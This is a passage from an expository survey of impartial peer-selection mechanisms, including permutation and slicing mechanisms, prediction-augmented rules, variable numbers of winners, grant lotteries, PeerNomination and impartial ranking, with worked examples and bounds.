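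Let Z be an agent with the most nominations, d. Z is equally likely to be in any position among itself and its d nominators, so the number of nominators ahead of Z is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to d. The average is d/2, and the winner has at least that many nominations on average.

Alon and colleagues conjectured that a ½-optimal mechanism existed, but the best they could guarantee was ¼-optimal. Fischer and Klimm were the first to improve on that for general groups, in 2013, and their result settled the question for a single prize with unrestricted ballots.

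### When everyone must nominate someone

No mechanism can guarantee more than one half because of an unusual case in which only one agent nominates anybody. The permutation mechanism does better if abstentions are forbidden. Following the nominations from any agent then eventually leads back to an agent already visited, so some of the nominations form a ring. In any order, at least one nomination in the ring runs from an earlier agent to a later one, so the winner always has at least one nomination.

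If nobody abstains and nobody has more than one nomination, everyone has exactly one, so any choice is optimal. If the leader has two, both nominators come before the leader in a third of the orders, and the winner then has two nominations. In the other orders the winner has at least one, so the average is at least 4/3, or two thirds of the maximum. Leaders with three or more nominations are harder to analyse. Fischer and Klimm first proved a guarantee of 7/12 for all cases without abstentions and later raised it to 67/108, about 0.62.

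An example with four agents shows that no impartial mechanism can do much better. As in Holzman and Moulin's proof, it is enough to consider lotteries that treat all agents alike.

- Ann and Ben nominate each other, and so do Carla and Dan. Everybody is in the same position, so each has a chance of one quarter.
- Dan switches from Carla to both Ann and Ben. His chance is still one quarter. Ann and Ben are in the same position as each other, so each has a chance of at most three eighths.
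- Ann switches from Ben to Carla. Her chance is still at most three eighths, but she now has two nominations and everyone else has one.

The winner then has at most 2 × ⅜ + 1 × ⅝ = 1.375 nominations on average, or 11/16 of the maximum. This upper bound rises towards 3/4 as the group grows.

*Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* proves that the permutation mechanism guarantees exactly two thirds in the single-nomination setting. Fischer and Klimm's earlier analysis allowed for rivals whose strength was chosen separately for each order to do the most damage, but real rivals receive the same nominations whatever the order. The newer proof sets the chances of a rival doing well for all orders together. It also shows that a low count for the leader never makes a rival less likely to do well, which protects the average when the leader comes early.

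The guarantee improves with the leader's number of nominations, d. For even d it is (3d + 2)/(4d + 4), and for odd d above 1 it is the same as for d − 1:

| Leader's nominations | Guaranteed fraction |
| --- | --- |
| 2 or 3 | 0.667 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.700 |
| 10 or 11 | 0.727 |
| Very many | approaches 0.75 |

The worst case has one leader and a crowd of agents who each have half as many nominations. An example is 99 people who nominate one another in a ring and a hundredth who nominates one of the 99, giving that person two nominations. Someone with a count of one nearly always appears late in the order, so the leader can rely on winning only if both its nominators come before it.

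A more elaborate lottery guarantees slightly more than two thirds. With five or fewer agents, it uses random dictatorship, which guarantees 1/2 + 1/n, or 0.7 for five. In larger groups, it runs the permutation mechanism about 79 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it runs a rule that gives the most nominated agent a chance of one half, or three quarters when that agent leads by at least two nominations without the help of its own ballot. That rule does well when one agent stands out with two or three nominations, where the permutation mechanism does badly. The combination guarantees 2105/3147, or about 0.669.

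The gain of 0.002 has no practical value, but it proves that the permutation mechanism is not optimal here, although it is when ballots are unrestricted. The best known upper bound is 76/105 (about 0.724), which comes from groups of seven. For large groups, the upper bound approaches 3/4, and no one knows whether any mechanism can get close to it.

### When the leader has many nominations

In an election with thousands of voters, the leader will usually have far more than two or three nominations. Bousquet and colleagues proved that the permutation mechanism's guarantee approaches three quarters as the leader's nominations increase, even if agents may abstain or nominate as many others as they like. The guarantee goes no higher, however popular the leader is. If many rivals have half as many nominations as the leader, one of them is almost certain to have all its nominators ahead of it in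 the random order. The leader can beat that rival only if more than half of its own nominators come before it, which happens about half the time. Otherwise the winner has half as many nominations as the leader, so the average is about three quarters of the leader's total.

The order is the cause of the loss, because a popular agent who comes early is judged on few nominations. It would be better to put popular agents last, but the organisers cannot use the ballots of agents who might still win to find out who is popular. The *slicing mechanism* of Bousquet and colleagues gets around this by giving up a few agents:

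1. Draw a random sample that includes each agent with a small probability ε. These agents cannot win. Use their nominations to estimate how popular everyone else is.
2. Sort the remaining agents into slices by estimated popularity.
3. Go through the slices from the least to the most popular, always keeping one candidate. In each slice, eliminate most of the members at random, holding back a fraction ε, and count the nominations of everyone eliminated so far. Find the remaining agent with the most counted nominations, eliminate the rest of the slice, and compare again to choose the next candidate.

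As before, only eliminated agents' nominations count, so the mechanism is impartial. By the time the organisers reach the most popular agents, nearly everyone else has been eliminated, so almost all nominations count.

The difficult case is a leader whose supporters are themselves popular. They fall into the same slice as the leader or the next one, so many of them are still in the running when the leader's slice is considered. In that case, many agents are nearly as popular as the leader, and the few agents that the organisers hold back very probably include one of them. Most of that agent's nominators are already out of the running, so its count is high, and the winner is nearly as popular as the leader even if the leader loses.

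The slicing mechanism reaches any target below 100 per cent if the leader has enough nominations, and the number needed does not depend on the size of the group. But the proof guarantees more than the permutation mechanism's three quarters only when the leader has over 2 × 10¹⁵ nominations. Bousquet and colleagues did not try to make this threshold small, and the mechanism may well do better in ordinary elections than they proved. Still, the theorem alone gives a real organisation no reason to prefer the slicing mechanism to the simpler permutation mechanism.

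### Judging by the gap

Judged by a ratio, picking someone with one nomination when another agent has two is a serious failure, although a prize committee might not care. In *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019) proposed judging mechanisms by the additive gap, which is the difference between the highest number of nominations and the winner's, averaged over the mechanism's random draws. They calculated that the slicing mechanism keeps this gap to the order of n^(8/9) for n agents, and found two simpler mechanisms that do better.

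In the single-nomination setting, the organisers draw k names at random, putting each back before the next draw. Everyone whom a sampled agent nominated goes on the shortlist, except the sampled agents themselves. The winner is the shortlisted agent with the most nominations from agents not on the shortlist. Nobody can nominate themselves onto the shortlist, and the ballots of those on it don't count, so the mechanism is impartial.

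The shortlist has at most k people, so a leader who is on it loses at most k nominations. The main risk is that the leader is left off, because the sample contains either the leader or none of the leader's supporters. A larger sample is more likely to include a supporter but increases the number of nominations the leader can lose. The best balance is a sample of roughly √n draws, which gives an average gap of the same order. With 100 agents and five draws, the average gap is under 11 nominations. For a group of that size, the deterministic deletion rule described earlier guarantees a gap of at most 24, whereas a lottery's gap can be much larger than its average.

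With unrestricted ballots, randomness helps much more, since no deterministic rule can guarantee a gap smaller than n − 1. Caragiannis and colleagues let a random jury choose the winner. With the best jury size, the average gap grows a little faster than n^(2/3). In a group of a million, a jury of about 38,000 keeps the average gap below 77,000, or about 8 per cent of the group. For 100 agents, the bound is larger than the group, so it provides no useful guarantee.

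Both mechanisms choose their sample without looking at the ballots. For single nominations, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that any deterministic impartial rule must do this if it picks its winner from the sample's nominees and does not let sampled agents affect who is in the sample. No lottery over such rules can therefore have a gap of lower order than √n. If some agent has a chance of at least 1/√n of being sampled, that agent may be everyone's favourite, and excluding it that often loses about √n nominations on average. If no agent's chance is that high, a leader with √n/2 supporters cannot win at least half the time, because the sample contains none of them. Other kinds of mechanism might still beat this limit.

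### A prediction from outside

Organisers often have some idea of who deserves to win before they collect any ballots. *Impartial selection with prior information* shows how much that can help. Its rule with a default agent keeps the expected gap to the order of (ln n)² when nominations are independent and each agent has a known probability of being nominated that is the same for every nominator. If the probabilities also depend on who is nominating, the guarantee weakens to the order of √(n ln n). Both results assume the probabilities are correct.

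Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm studied in 2025 what happens when the information may be wrong. In their model, a non-voter, such as an expert or a language model, predicts which agent will have the most nominations. A mechanism is *α-consistent* if it guarantees the fraction α of the maximum when the prediction is right, and *β-robust* if it guarantees the fraction β however wrong the prediction is. Giving the prize to the predicted agent is 1-consistent and 0-robust. The permutation mechanism ignores predictions, so it is ½-consistent and ½-robust.

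Cembrano and colleagues modify the permutation mechanism by moving the predicted agent towards the end of the order, where more of its nominations count. Every other agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the predicted agent gets a fixed number ρ between ½ and 1. The organisers then take the agents from the lowest number to the highest. The rest of the mechanism is unchanged.

Each of the predicted agent's nominators comes before it with probability ρ. Since the winner has at least as many nominations from earlier agents as anyone else, the mechanism is ρ-consistent. If the prediction is wrong, each of the true leader's nominators comes before the leader with probability 1/2, except that the predicted agent, if it is one of them, does so with probability only 1 − ρ. In the worst case, the leader's only nomination comes from the predicted agent, so the mechanism is (1 − ρ)-robust.

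With ρ = 0.9, the guarantee is 90 per cent of the maximum if the prediction is accurate and only 10 per cent if it is wrong. But the worst case is again a leader with a single nomination. If the leader has ten nominations, one of them from the predicted agent, the guarantee with a wrong prediction is 46 per cent, almost as good as with no prediction.

With unrestricted ballots, α + β can never exceed 1, for much the same reason that one half is the limit without predictions. Suppose the prediction names Ben, and Ann and Ben nominate each other. If Ben withdraws his nomination, only Ben is nominated and the prediction is right, so his chance of winning must be at least α. If Ann withdraws hers instead, only Ann is nominated and the prediction is wrong, so her chance must be at least β. Withdrawing a nomination doesn't change the chance of the agent who withdraws it, so when they nominate each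 other, Ben's chance is still at least α and Ann's is still at least β. Their chances cannot add up to more than 1, so α + β cannot either.

A plain lottery that gives the prize to the predicted agent 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs the ordinary permutation mechanism, is also 0.9-consistent and 0.1-robust. But if every agent except Ann names only Ann and the prediction names Ben, the lottery gives Ben the prize at least 80 per cent of the time. In a large group, the modified order almost always gives it to Ann, so it is the better choice.

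Using predictions weakens the worst-case guarantee much less in the single-nomination setting. Putting the predicted agent last makes the mechanism 1-consistent and ½-robust, and no 1-consistent impartial mechanism can be more robust. The guarantee is lower when the prediction is wrong because the predicted agent's own ballot never counts. That ballot matters less when the leader has more support. The guarantee under a wrong prediction is 0.625 if the leader has four nominations and 0.7 if it has ten. Tossing a coin between this order and a fully random one guarantees 5/6 of the maximum if the prediction is right and 7/12 if it is wrong. If the predicted agent has 80 per cent as many nominations as the leader, putting it last guarantees at least 80 per cent of the maximum, so a slightly wrong prediction does little harm.

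To fill k places, Cembrano and colleagues put one predicted agent in each of k random groups. They then choose one winner from each group with a modified order, also counting nominations from outside the group. For ten places and ρ = ½, this guarantees 95 per cent of the maximum if the prediction is right and 59 per cent if it is wrong, while a similar mechanism without predictions guarantees 62 per cent. The guarantee with a wrong prediction never rises above about 63 per cent, however many places there are. The partition mechanism of Alon and colleagues approaches 100 per cent as the number of places grows, without any prediction, so predictions are mainly useful when there are few places.

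All these mechanisms are impartial only if no agent's report can influence the prediction. If an expert read the ballots before naming a favourite, agents would again have a reason to lie. A forecast based on last year's ballots keeps this year's prize impartial, but it gives agents who expect to compete again a reason to vote strategically now. Cembrano and colleagues have not yet tested their mechanisms on real votes.

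## What is gained by letting the number of winners vary?

In the four-agent example, A, B and C each clear a bar that leaves out their own scores, but there are only two places. Random splits and random orders solve this problem by ignoring some of the reports. If the organisers can afford a third prize, a simpler solution is to let all three win.

C came third when it was honest but could take second place by marking B down. It has no reason to lie if it gets the same result either way. The organisers can ensure this either by making C a winner even when it is honest, which may produce extra winners, or by making C lose even when it lies, which may leave a prize unawarded.

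### Leaving the prize unawarded

The simplest rule of this sort sets a threshold before anyone votes and selects every agent whose nominations reach it. An agent's ballot affects neither its own count nor the threshold, so the rule is impartial. When each agent makes one nomination, the threshold also limits the number of winners. A hundred agents cast 100 nominations, so a threshold of 51 allows at most one winner, a threshold of 34 at most two, and a threshold of 10 at most ten.

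With a single prize, the threshold therefore has to be 51, and an agent with 50 nominations may get nothing. The additive gap is as large as under majority with default, though the organisers never have to give the prize to a default agent whom nobody nominated. Because the threshold is fixed, nobody reaches it if the votes are scattered, and everybody might if agents may nominate as many colleagues as they like.

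The deletion rule described earlier, which uses thresholds of 10 and 16 for a group of 100, sets a lower bar. The danger is that Ann, a leading agent, could help herself by changing her ballot if the change affected whether the organisers deleted somebody else's. Cembrano and colleagues prove that this cannot happen. Ann would need 16 nominations to be in contention, and her change would have to work through a chain of other agents with at least 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 16. Together they would need 107 nominations, but the group casts only 100, and allowing for the difference between Ann's two possible ballots raises the limit only to 102.

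Longer ballots weaken the rule because they make longer chains possible. If each of the 100 agents may name up to five others, the two thresholds have to rise to about 28 and 41, and the gap can reach 56 nominations instead of 24. As long as the number of names per ballot stays fixed, the gap still grows only with the square root of the size of the group. If ballots are unrestricted, the same condition puts the higher threshold at 141 or more, and since nobody can have more than 99 nominations, the rule would never award the prize.

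The argument about tiers of agents also covers rules that may withhold the prize, so a cleverer rule would not help. Cembrano and colleagues extend the argument to shorter ballots, showing that if each agent may name up to d others, every deterministic impartial rule with at most one winner has a gap of at least d in some case.

The option of giving extra prizes gains a good deal more.

### Counting near misses as winners

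Shohei Tamura and Shinji Ohseto published a rule called *plurality with runners-up* for the single-nomination setting in 2014. Everyone with the most nominations wins. If one agent leads by exactly one nomination, any runner-up who nominated the leader also wins.

Suppose five agents nominate one another in a ring: Ann names Ben, Ben names Carla, Carla names Dan, Dan names Eve and Eve names Ann. Everyone has one nomination, so all five win. The table shows what happens if Ann names Carla instead.

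| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eve | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann names Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All five |
| Ann names Carla | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Ann and Carla |

Ann, Dan and Eve are each one nomination behind Carla, but only Ann nominated her, so only Ann wins with her.

Tamura (2015), in *Characterizing minimal impartial rules for awarding prizes*, gives an equivalent description that makes the impartiality obvious. An agent wins if nobody has more nominations than it does when its own ballot is ignored, so its ballot cannot affect whether it wins. Without Ann's ballot, Carla has one nomination, the same as Ann, so Ann wins. Without Dan's ballot, which names Eve, Carla still has two and Dan loses.

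Every winner is at most one nomination behind the leader. With four or more agents, the rule also satisfies both positive and negative unanimity, which Holzman and Moulin proved impossible for an impartial rule that always picks exactly one winner.

The extra winners are hard to avoid. Tamura considers impartial rules that always choose somebody and meet three further conditions: they treat all candidates alike, two agents who swap nominations do not affect anybody else's result, and extra nominations never hurt the winners who receive them. Every such rule must choose at least the winners that plurality with runners-up chooses. In a ring, in which each agent nominates the next, all agents are in the same position, so the rule must choose all of them. If extra nominations then raise some of them to a higher shared lead, those agents still win. Finally, a runner-up who nominated a leader one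 ahead of it would have tied for first place and won if it had instead named somebody with no nominations. By impartiality, it must win with its actual ballot too.

Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Optimal Impartial Correspondences*, prove that even without those three conditions, no impartial rule can always award the prize and give it only to the most nominated agents, however many winners it allows. A ring of five agents in which Ann names Ben is again enough to show why. If Ann names Carla instead, Carla has the most nominations and must be the only winner. Ann loses, and because her own vote cannot affect whether she wins, she must also lose when she names Ben. The same reasoning applies to the other four, so nobody in the ring wins.

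### Limiting the number of winners

A prize means little if everyone wins it. Tamura and Ohseto also described a version with at most two winners. The organisers fix an order for breaking ties, and an agent wins if it would come first, after any tie-break, when its own ballot is ignored. If ties go to the first name in the alphabet, Ann is the only winner in the ring. If she names Carla instead, Ann and Carla both win, as before.

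Cembrano and colleagues extend this version to ballots with several names. If each agent may name up to d others, there are at most d + 1 winners, all within one nomination of the leader. The winner who ranks lowest on nominations and tie-breaks comes first when the organisers ignore its own ballot. That ballot must therefore include every winner who ranks above it, and it holds at most d names. With ten names per ballot, the organisers need at most 11 prizes, however large the group is.

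With unrestricted ballots, nearly everyone could still win. The organisers can limit the number of winners to k by ignoring each agent's nominations of the r agents immediately ahead of it in the tie-break order, where r is (n − 2)/(k − 1) rounded down. If two winners have the same number of nominations, the later one in the order must have nominated the earlier one. That nomination counts only if they are more than r places apart, so the order has room for only k such winners. Nobody loses more than r nominations, so every winner is within r + 1 nominations of the leader. The table gives the result for 100 agents.

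| Most winners allowed | Largest gap between the leader and any winner |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 99 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 3 |

By this measure, a second prize does not narrow the gap, a third halves it, and each later one helps less than the one before. Cembrano and colleagues do not know whether these figures are the best possible.

### One order, read in both directions

The table compares rules by their weakest winners. If the organisers care about the winners' combined support, two prizes are enough for a useful guarantee, even with unrestricted ballots and no lottery. In *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices*, Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm (2017) run the permutation mechanism twice on one fixed order, once front to back and once back to front. Each run is impartial, so choosing everyone who wins at least one of them is impartial too. There is only one winner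 if the same agent wins both runs.

In the three-person office, Carla has two nominations and Ann and Ben have one each. In the order Ann, Ben, Carla, the forward run picks Carla and the backward run picks Ann. In any other order, Carla is also one of the two winners.

In larger groups the leader can lose, but the winners together always have at least as many nominations as the leader. The forward winner has at least as many nominations from agents in front of it as the leader does, and the backward winner has at least as many from agents behind it. Each of the leader's nominators is either in front of the leader or behind it, so these two counts add up to at least the leader's total. The argument also holds when one agent wins both runs. Since the leader has at least half the nominations of the best pair, the mechanism is ½-optimal for two places.

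No deterministic impartial rule with at most two winners can guarantee more than half of the nominations held by the two most-nominated agents. Suppose three agents nominate one another in a ring. At least one of them loses, and because the rule is impartial, that agent still loses if it withdraws its nomination. It is then one of two agents with one nomination each, so the rule selects at most one of the two nominations. With up to k winners and a ring of k + 1 agents, the same argument gives a limit of (k − 1)/k.

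The known rules are far from this limit when there are many places. Awarding only two of the k places guarantees 1/k of the best total, and the rule with overlapping groups guarantees about k/(2n) when it applies. With 100 agents and 20 places, these guarantees are 5 and 10 per cent, while the limit is 95 per cent. Bjelde and colleagues found no obvious way to adapt their idea to more winners, because an order has only two directions.

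Lotteries gain less from the freedom to choose fewer winners, because they already have a positive guarantee without it. With one prize they gain nothing, because the best possible guarantee is one half either way. With up to two winners, running the mechanism in both directions of a random order guarantees two thirds. The best lottery that Bjelde and colleagues give for choosing exactly two guarantees 7/12, and no such lottery can guarantee more than two thirds. With three agents the freedom certainly helps, since the best possible guarantee is three quarters with up to two winners and two thirds with exactly two.

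Cembrano and colleagues also combine the two directions with a prediction. They put the two agents whom an outsider expects to lead at opposite ends of the order. Every nomination for the agent at the back counts in the forward run, and every nomination for the agent at the front counts in the backward run, so the winners have at least as many nominations as the predicted pair. The result is therefore optimal if the prediction is right, and the guarantee of one half still holds if it is wrong, because it holds for any order. With one prize and unrestricted ballots, every improvement under a right prediction weakened the guarantee under a wrong one.

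### A lottery that sometimes picks nobody

Grant applicants cannot read every proposal, so Kurokawa and colleagues designed a mechanism for the case in which each applicant scores m of the others. It draws the winners from a pool slightly larger than the number of grants, k:

1. Put the k proposals with the highest scores in the pool.
2. Add every other applicant who would have been in the top k after giving a zero to each proposal they reviewed.
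3. With probability equal to the size of the pool divided by k + m, draw k winners from the pool at random. Otherwise, fund nobody.

At most m applicants can enter in step 2, so the pool never has more than k + m members and the probability in step 3 never exceeds 1. Applicants cannot get into the pool by lying, because step 2 already gives them the benefit of the most useful lie. They can still affect the pool's size, since giving a rival a low score may push that rival out. If the organisers always drew k winners, a smaller pool would mean better odds for those left in it. Step 3 removes this advantage by making it less likely that there are any winners when the pool is smaller, so each member's chance is always k/(k + m).

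With 20 grants and seven reviews each, a proposal in the pool has a 20/27 chance of winning, or 74 per cent. The top 20 proposals are always in the pool, so the mechanism achieves on average at least 74 per cent of what top-k selection would achieve with honest scores. But the clearer the ranking is, the more often nobody gets a grant. If seven losing applicants are close enough to the cut-off to enter the pool, there are always 20 winners. If none are, nobody gets a grant about a quarter of the time.

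Kurokawa and colleagues point out that a finer lottery can avoid empty outcomes, as long as each member of the pool keeps the same chance. In the example, the organisers would fund 14 or 15 proposals when there are no near misses and 20 when there are seven. This is much easier for a funder to accept, but the mechanism gives out the fewest grants when the reviewers' verdict is clearest.

The loss is small when there are many more grants than reviews per applicant. With 49 grants and seven reviews, the guarantee is 87.5 per cent. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that impartial mechanisms can do hardly any better when the number of grants is the square of the number of reviews per applicant, as it is here, and there are very many applicants.

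### Judging each proposal separately

Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020), in *PEERNOMINATION*, return to a fixed bar but apply it to the reviewers' relative judgements. If the organisers want to fund k of the n proposals, a good proposal should usually rank in the top k/n of each reviewer's pile. Each reviewer therefore nominates that share of their pile, and a proposal wins if at least half its reviewers nominate it.

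Suppose there are 130 proposals, 30 grants and nine reviews per applicant. Each reviewer's quota is 9 × 30/130, or about 2.08, so a reviewer nominates their top two proposals for certain and the third with a probability of 8 per cent. A proposal needs five nominations out of nine to win a grant. An applicant's own report affects neither the nominations their proposal receives nor the number it needs, so the mechanism is impartial. It does not need to split the applicants into groups, and a better ranking from a reviewer never hurts a proposal.

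Reviewers also do not have to rank their whole pile. In *PeerNomination*, a later and longer version, Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2023) ask them only to name enough proposals to fill the quota and to mark the one that counts as a fraction. Their method also lets the organisers give less weight to unreliable reviewers, with weights designed to keep the mechanism strategyproof. Otherwise, if Ann had reviewed Ben harshly and both reviewed Carla, Ben could score Carla in a way that made Ann look unreliable, so that her review of him counted for less.

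The mechanism decides on each proposal separately, so the number of winners can match the target only on average, and only if reviewers judge accurately. In the example, the average is slightly above 27, while the target is 30. Mattei and colleagues correct this by adding a little slack to the quota, here 0.13. The organisers must choose the slack before they see the reviews. If they raised the quota afterwards to reach 30 winners, reviewers could help their own proposals by nominating proposals that had no chance of winning, because fewer would then pass and the quota would rise.

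When reviewers disagree, the number of winners can be far from the target. If all 130 applicants ranked their piles at random, about six proposals would win. Disagreement in a small group can also produce too many winners. Suppose three agents compete for one prize, and each ranks a different agent first. The quota is two thirds, so each agent independently wins with a probability of two thirds. All three win 30 per cent of the time, and nobody wins 4 per cent of the time. Mattei and colleagues argue that accepting this uncertainty makes the mechanism more accurate, and their simulations support this.

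### Budgets and tracks

Funders often limit something other than the number of winners. A telescope has a fixed number of hours, and proposals need different amounts of time. A conference may have a separate limit for each track. Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024), in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, study any limit that a set of winners still meets after one is removed. They show that the two-group partition mechanism keeps its guarantee of one quarter if the organisers choose the best set within the limit from one group, instead of a single winner.

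Cembrano and colleagues also adapt the idea of counting near misses to budgets. The usual way to fill a schedule is to rank proposals by score per hour and accept them in order until the next one does not fit. An applicant can improve its place in this ranking only by lowering somebody else's score, so the organisers add the applicants who could get in that way. The longer list does not fit the schedule, so the organisers divide it into at most d + 2 sets that do, where d is the number of others each agent may score, and pick one set at random. Every agent on the list has the same chance, and the guarantee is 1/(d + 2). That is one third when each agent scores one other, but it is lower than the partition mechanism's one quarter when each agent scores three or more.

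If no proposal needs a large part of the schedule, the organisers can do without the lottery. They plan as if they had less time and keep the rest in reserve for proposals that narrowly miss out. Suppose a telescope has 100 nights, no proposal needs more than five and each applicant scores one other. The organisers keep five nights in reserve, and the mechanism of Cembrano and colleagues guarantees 90 per cent of the best possible total. If each applicant scores three others, the reserve is 15 nights and the guarantee is 80 per cent. If a single proposal could take all 100 nights, there would be no guarantee, because the problem would be the same as awarding one prize.

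Separate limits for each track are easier to handle. When each agent scores one other agent, a lottery guarantees an expected total score of at least half that of the highest-scoring permitted set, which is the best possible guarantee. The lottery gives a one-half chance of winning to each agent in that set and to each agent who could enter it by changing the scores it gives.

### Who can accept a variable number

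Many organisers already let the number of winners vary. Cembrano and colleagues mention conferences, which accept more or fewer papers depending on the submissions, and the Fields Medal in mathematics, which goes to two, three or four people every four years. They also mention job titles such as vice president, which cost almost nothing to award but lose their value if too many people hold them.

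Letting the number of winners vary works best when one winner's prize does not depend on how many others win. In the ring of five, Ann wins whether she names Ben or Carla, but naming Ben produces five winners and naming Carla produces two. If the winners share a sum of money, naming Carla raises Ann's share from a fifth to a half. The rule is still formally impartial, since her chance of winning has not changed, but she again has a reason to misreport. Prestige can have the same effect if a prize carries less of it when more people win. Fixed-size grants avoid the problem if the funder can pay for the largest possible number of winners.

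Leftover money can also bring back the incentive to push out rivals. Suppose a funder uses the lottery of Kurokawa and colleagues, funds nobody, and then runs it again for the same applicants. An applicant who pushes a rival out of the pool doesn't change their own chance in the first round but makes a second round more likely. The funder would do better to return the money or spend it on something these applicants cannot compete for.

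Other organisers cannot let the number of winners vary. A department that needs one head cannot appoint both Ann and Carla, and it cannot leave the post empty for long. It has to use a lottery, or name a default agent and accept that someone with little support may get the post.

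## Can a full ranking or a shared sum be decided impartially?

Awarding a prize only separates winners from losers, but teachers, promotion boards and business partners often have to give every agent a grade, a place in a ranking or a share of some money.

Grades are easy to assign impartially if students care only about their own mark. The teacher can base each mark entirely on the other students' reports, and one student's high mark takes nothing from anybody else. However, Olckers and Walsh's survey reports a proof by Ohseto that no such rule on a large finite scale can satisfy two modest requirements: a better grade never hurts the student who receives it, and the result respects any comparison on which all the graders agree. The method also stops being impartial if the teacher grades on a curve, because a student can then gain by lowering somebody else's mark.

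### Places in a ranking

Each place in a ranking goes to exactly one agent. A ranking rule is impartial if no agent's report can change its own place or, when the rule uses chance, its probability of getting each place. Taking the first k names in an impartial ranking is therefore an impartial way to select exactly k agents, so every limit on exact mechanisms also applies to impartial ranking rules.

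With two agents, only a fixed order is impartial, because if Ann's report could change Ben's place, it would also change her own. Holzman and Moulin (2011) state in their conference slides *Impartial ranking of peers* that with three agents, the only impartial rules either fix the whole order or fix one agent's place and let that agent order the other two.

Four agents are enough for every agent to be able to reach every place. In Holzman and Moulin's example, each agent sends the organisers a 0 or a 1, and the organisers look up the ranking, from first to last, in this table:

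| Ann, Ben | Carla 0, Dan 0 | Carla 1, Dan 0 | Carla 0, Dan 1 | Carla 1, Dan 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | A B C D | B A C D | A C B D | B C A D |
| 1, 0 | A D C B | D A C B | A D B C | D B A C |
| 0, 1 | D B A C | B A D C | D C B A | B C D A |
| 1, 1 | C D A B | C A D B | C D B A | C B D A |

If Ann changes her message, the ranking moves between the first two rows or between the last two, and her own place stays the same. The same holds for the other three agents. The table proves that such rules exist, but its 0s and 1s have no natural meaning, so this rule does not yet combine anyone's opinions.

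In *Impartial Rank Aggregation*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) construct a rule for any group of four or more in which each agent's message is a ranking of everybody, itself included. The rule is impartial, allows every agent to reach every place, and never moves an agent down because somebody ranked it higher. But it uses only whether each agent ranked one particular colleague above itself, and ignores the rest of the ranking.

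### Who stands above and below

An agent may care about who ranks above it, not only about its own place. *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other* (Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of freelancers who rank one another for a job. The applicant in fourth place has a better chance if the three above are weak. The rule in the table does not prevent agents from influencing who ranks above them. In the first column, when Ben sends a 1, Ann is third whatever she sends, but if she sends a 1, Carla ranks above her instead of Ben.

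Olckers and Walsh describe a stricter definition by Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues, under which agents can influence neither their own place nor who stands above or below them. With three agents, only Carla's report may affect the order of Ann and Ben, only Ann's the order of Ben and Carla, and only Ben's the order of Ann and Carla. If each of them could reverse the pair they judge, one combination of reports would put Ann above Ben, Ben above Carla and Carla above Ann, which is not a ranking. The organisers must therefore fix the order of at least one pair in advance. Cembrano and colleagues note that no rule meeting the strict definition lets every agent reach every place, and that the known workable rules give one agent a fixed place.

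Under either definition, unsigned ballots are useless. Suppose each ballot ranks everybody, including its author. Ann's place must stay the same when she changes her ballot. If the ballots are unsigned, the organisers cannot tell her ballot from Ben's, so her place must also stay the same when he changes his. This applies to every ballot, so her place never changes at all. A lottery does not help, because the same argument fixes her chance of getting each place. Nor does it help to have agents leave themselves out of their rankings, since the missing name shows who wrote the ballot. (Random dictatorship can use unsigned slips only because each carries a single name.)

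### What happens when everybody agrees

An impartial rule cannot always respect unanimous opinions. Suppose that whenever everybody ranks one agent above another, the final ranking must do so too. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no impartial rule meets this requirement, whatever the size of the group. Their argument is short for three agents:

1. Everybody reports Ben, Carla, Ann, so that is the final ranking.
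2. Carla switches to Ann, Ben, Carla. She stays second, because her report cannot move her. Everybody still ranks Ben above her, so he stays first.
3. Ben makes the same switch, and his report cannot move him from first place.
4. Ann makes the same switch. She was not first before, so she is not first now, although everybody ranks her first.

A weaker requirement is possible: if all the reports are identical, the rule must return that ranking. Holzman and Moulin meet it for six or more agents by choosing three leaders, say Ann, Ben and Carla. Each leader has a list of sets of three places, and no set is on two lists:

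| Leader | Sets of places |
| --- | --- |
| Ann | 123, 234, 345, 456, 156, 126 |
| Ben | 124, 235, 346, 145, 256, 136 |
| Carla | 125, 236, 134, 245, 356, 146 |

The organisers use Ann's report to choose a set of places from her list that contains the place she gives Ben but not the one she gives Carla. Ben's set contains the place he gives Carla but not the one he gives Ann, and Carla's contains the place she gives Ann but not the one she gives Ben. Ann then gets a place in Carla's set but not in Ben's, Ben gets one in Ann's set but not in Carla's, and Carla gets one in Ben's set but not in Ann's.

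No leader's report affects that leader's own place. Two leaders can never get the same place because, for example, Ann's place is in Carla's set and Ben's is outside it. If several places qualify for a leader, the other two leaders choose among them. The three leaders then choose a fourth agent and a place for it, those four place a fifth agent, and so on, so that each agent judges others only after its own place is settled.

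Suppose Ann puts Ben second and Carla fourth, Ben puts Ann first and Carla third, and Carla puts Ann first and Ben fourth. Taking the first suitable set on each list gives 123 for Ann, 235 for Ben and 125 for Carla. This ranks Ann first, Ben third and Carla fifth. Carla finishes lower than either Ann or Ben placed her, which can happen because the rule guarantees nothing when the leaders disagree.

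Cembrano and colleagues also use three decisive agents and show that five agents are enough for an impartial rule that always returns a unanimous ranking. A computer search proved that no such rule exists for four. Another weakness of these rules is that ranking somebody higher can move them down in the result. Nobody knows whether an impartial rule can avoid this and still produce every possible ranking. The decisive agents also have far more influence than anyone else, although drawing them at random gives everybody an equal chance of being one.

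Voters who rank outside candidates, rather than one another, face a different obstacle. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that voters prefer rankings that disagree with their own on fewer pairs of candidates. With five or more candidates and an even number of voters, no rule can treat voters equally, respect every unanimous comparison and leave nobody with a reason to lie. The same is true with four candidates if the number of voters is a multiple of four. A proof checker has verified the proof, which relies on a computer search. If voters need not be treated equally, a rule can meet the other two conditions by letting one voter decide, since that voter has no reason to lie. Among peers this rule is not impartial, because the deciding voter would also choose their own place.

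### Staying close to an ordinary ranking

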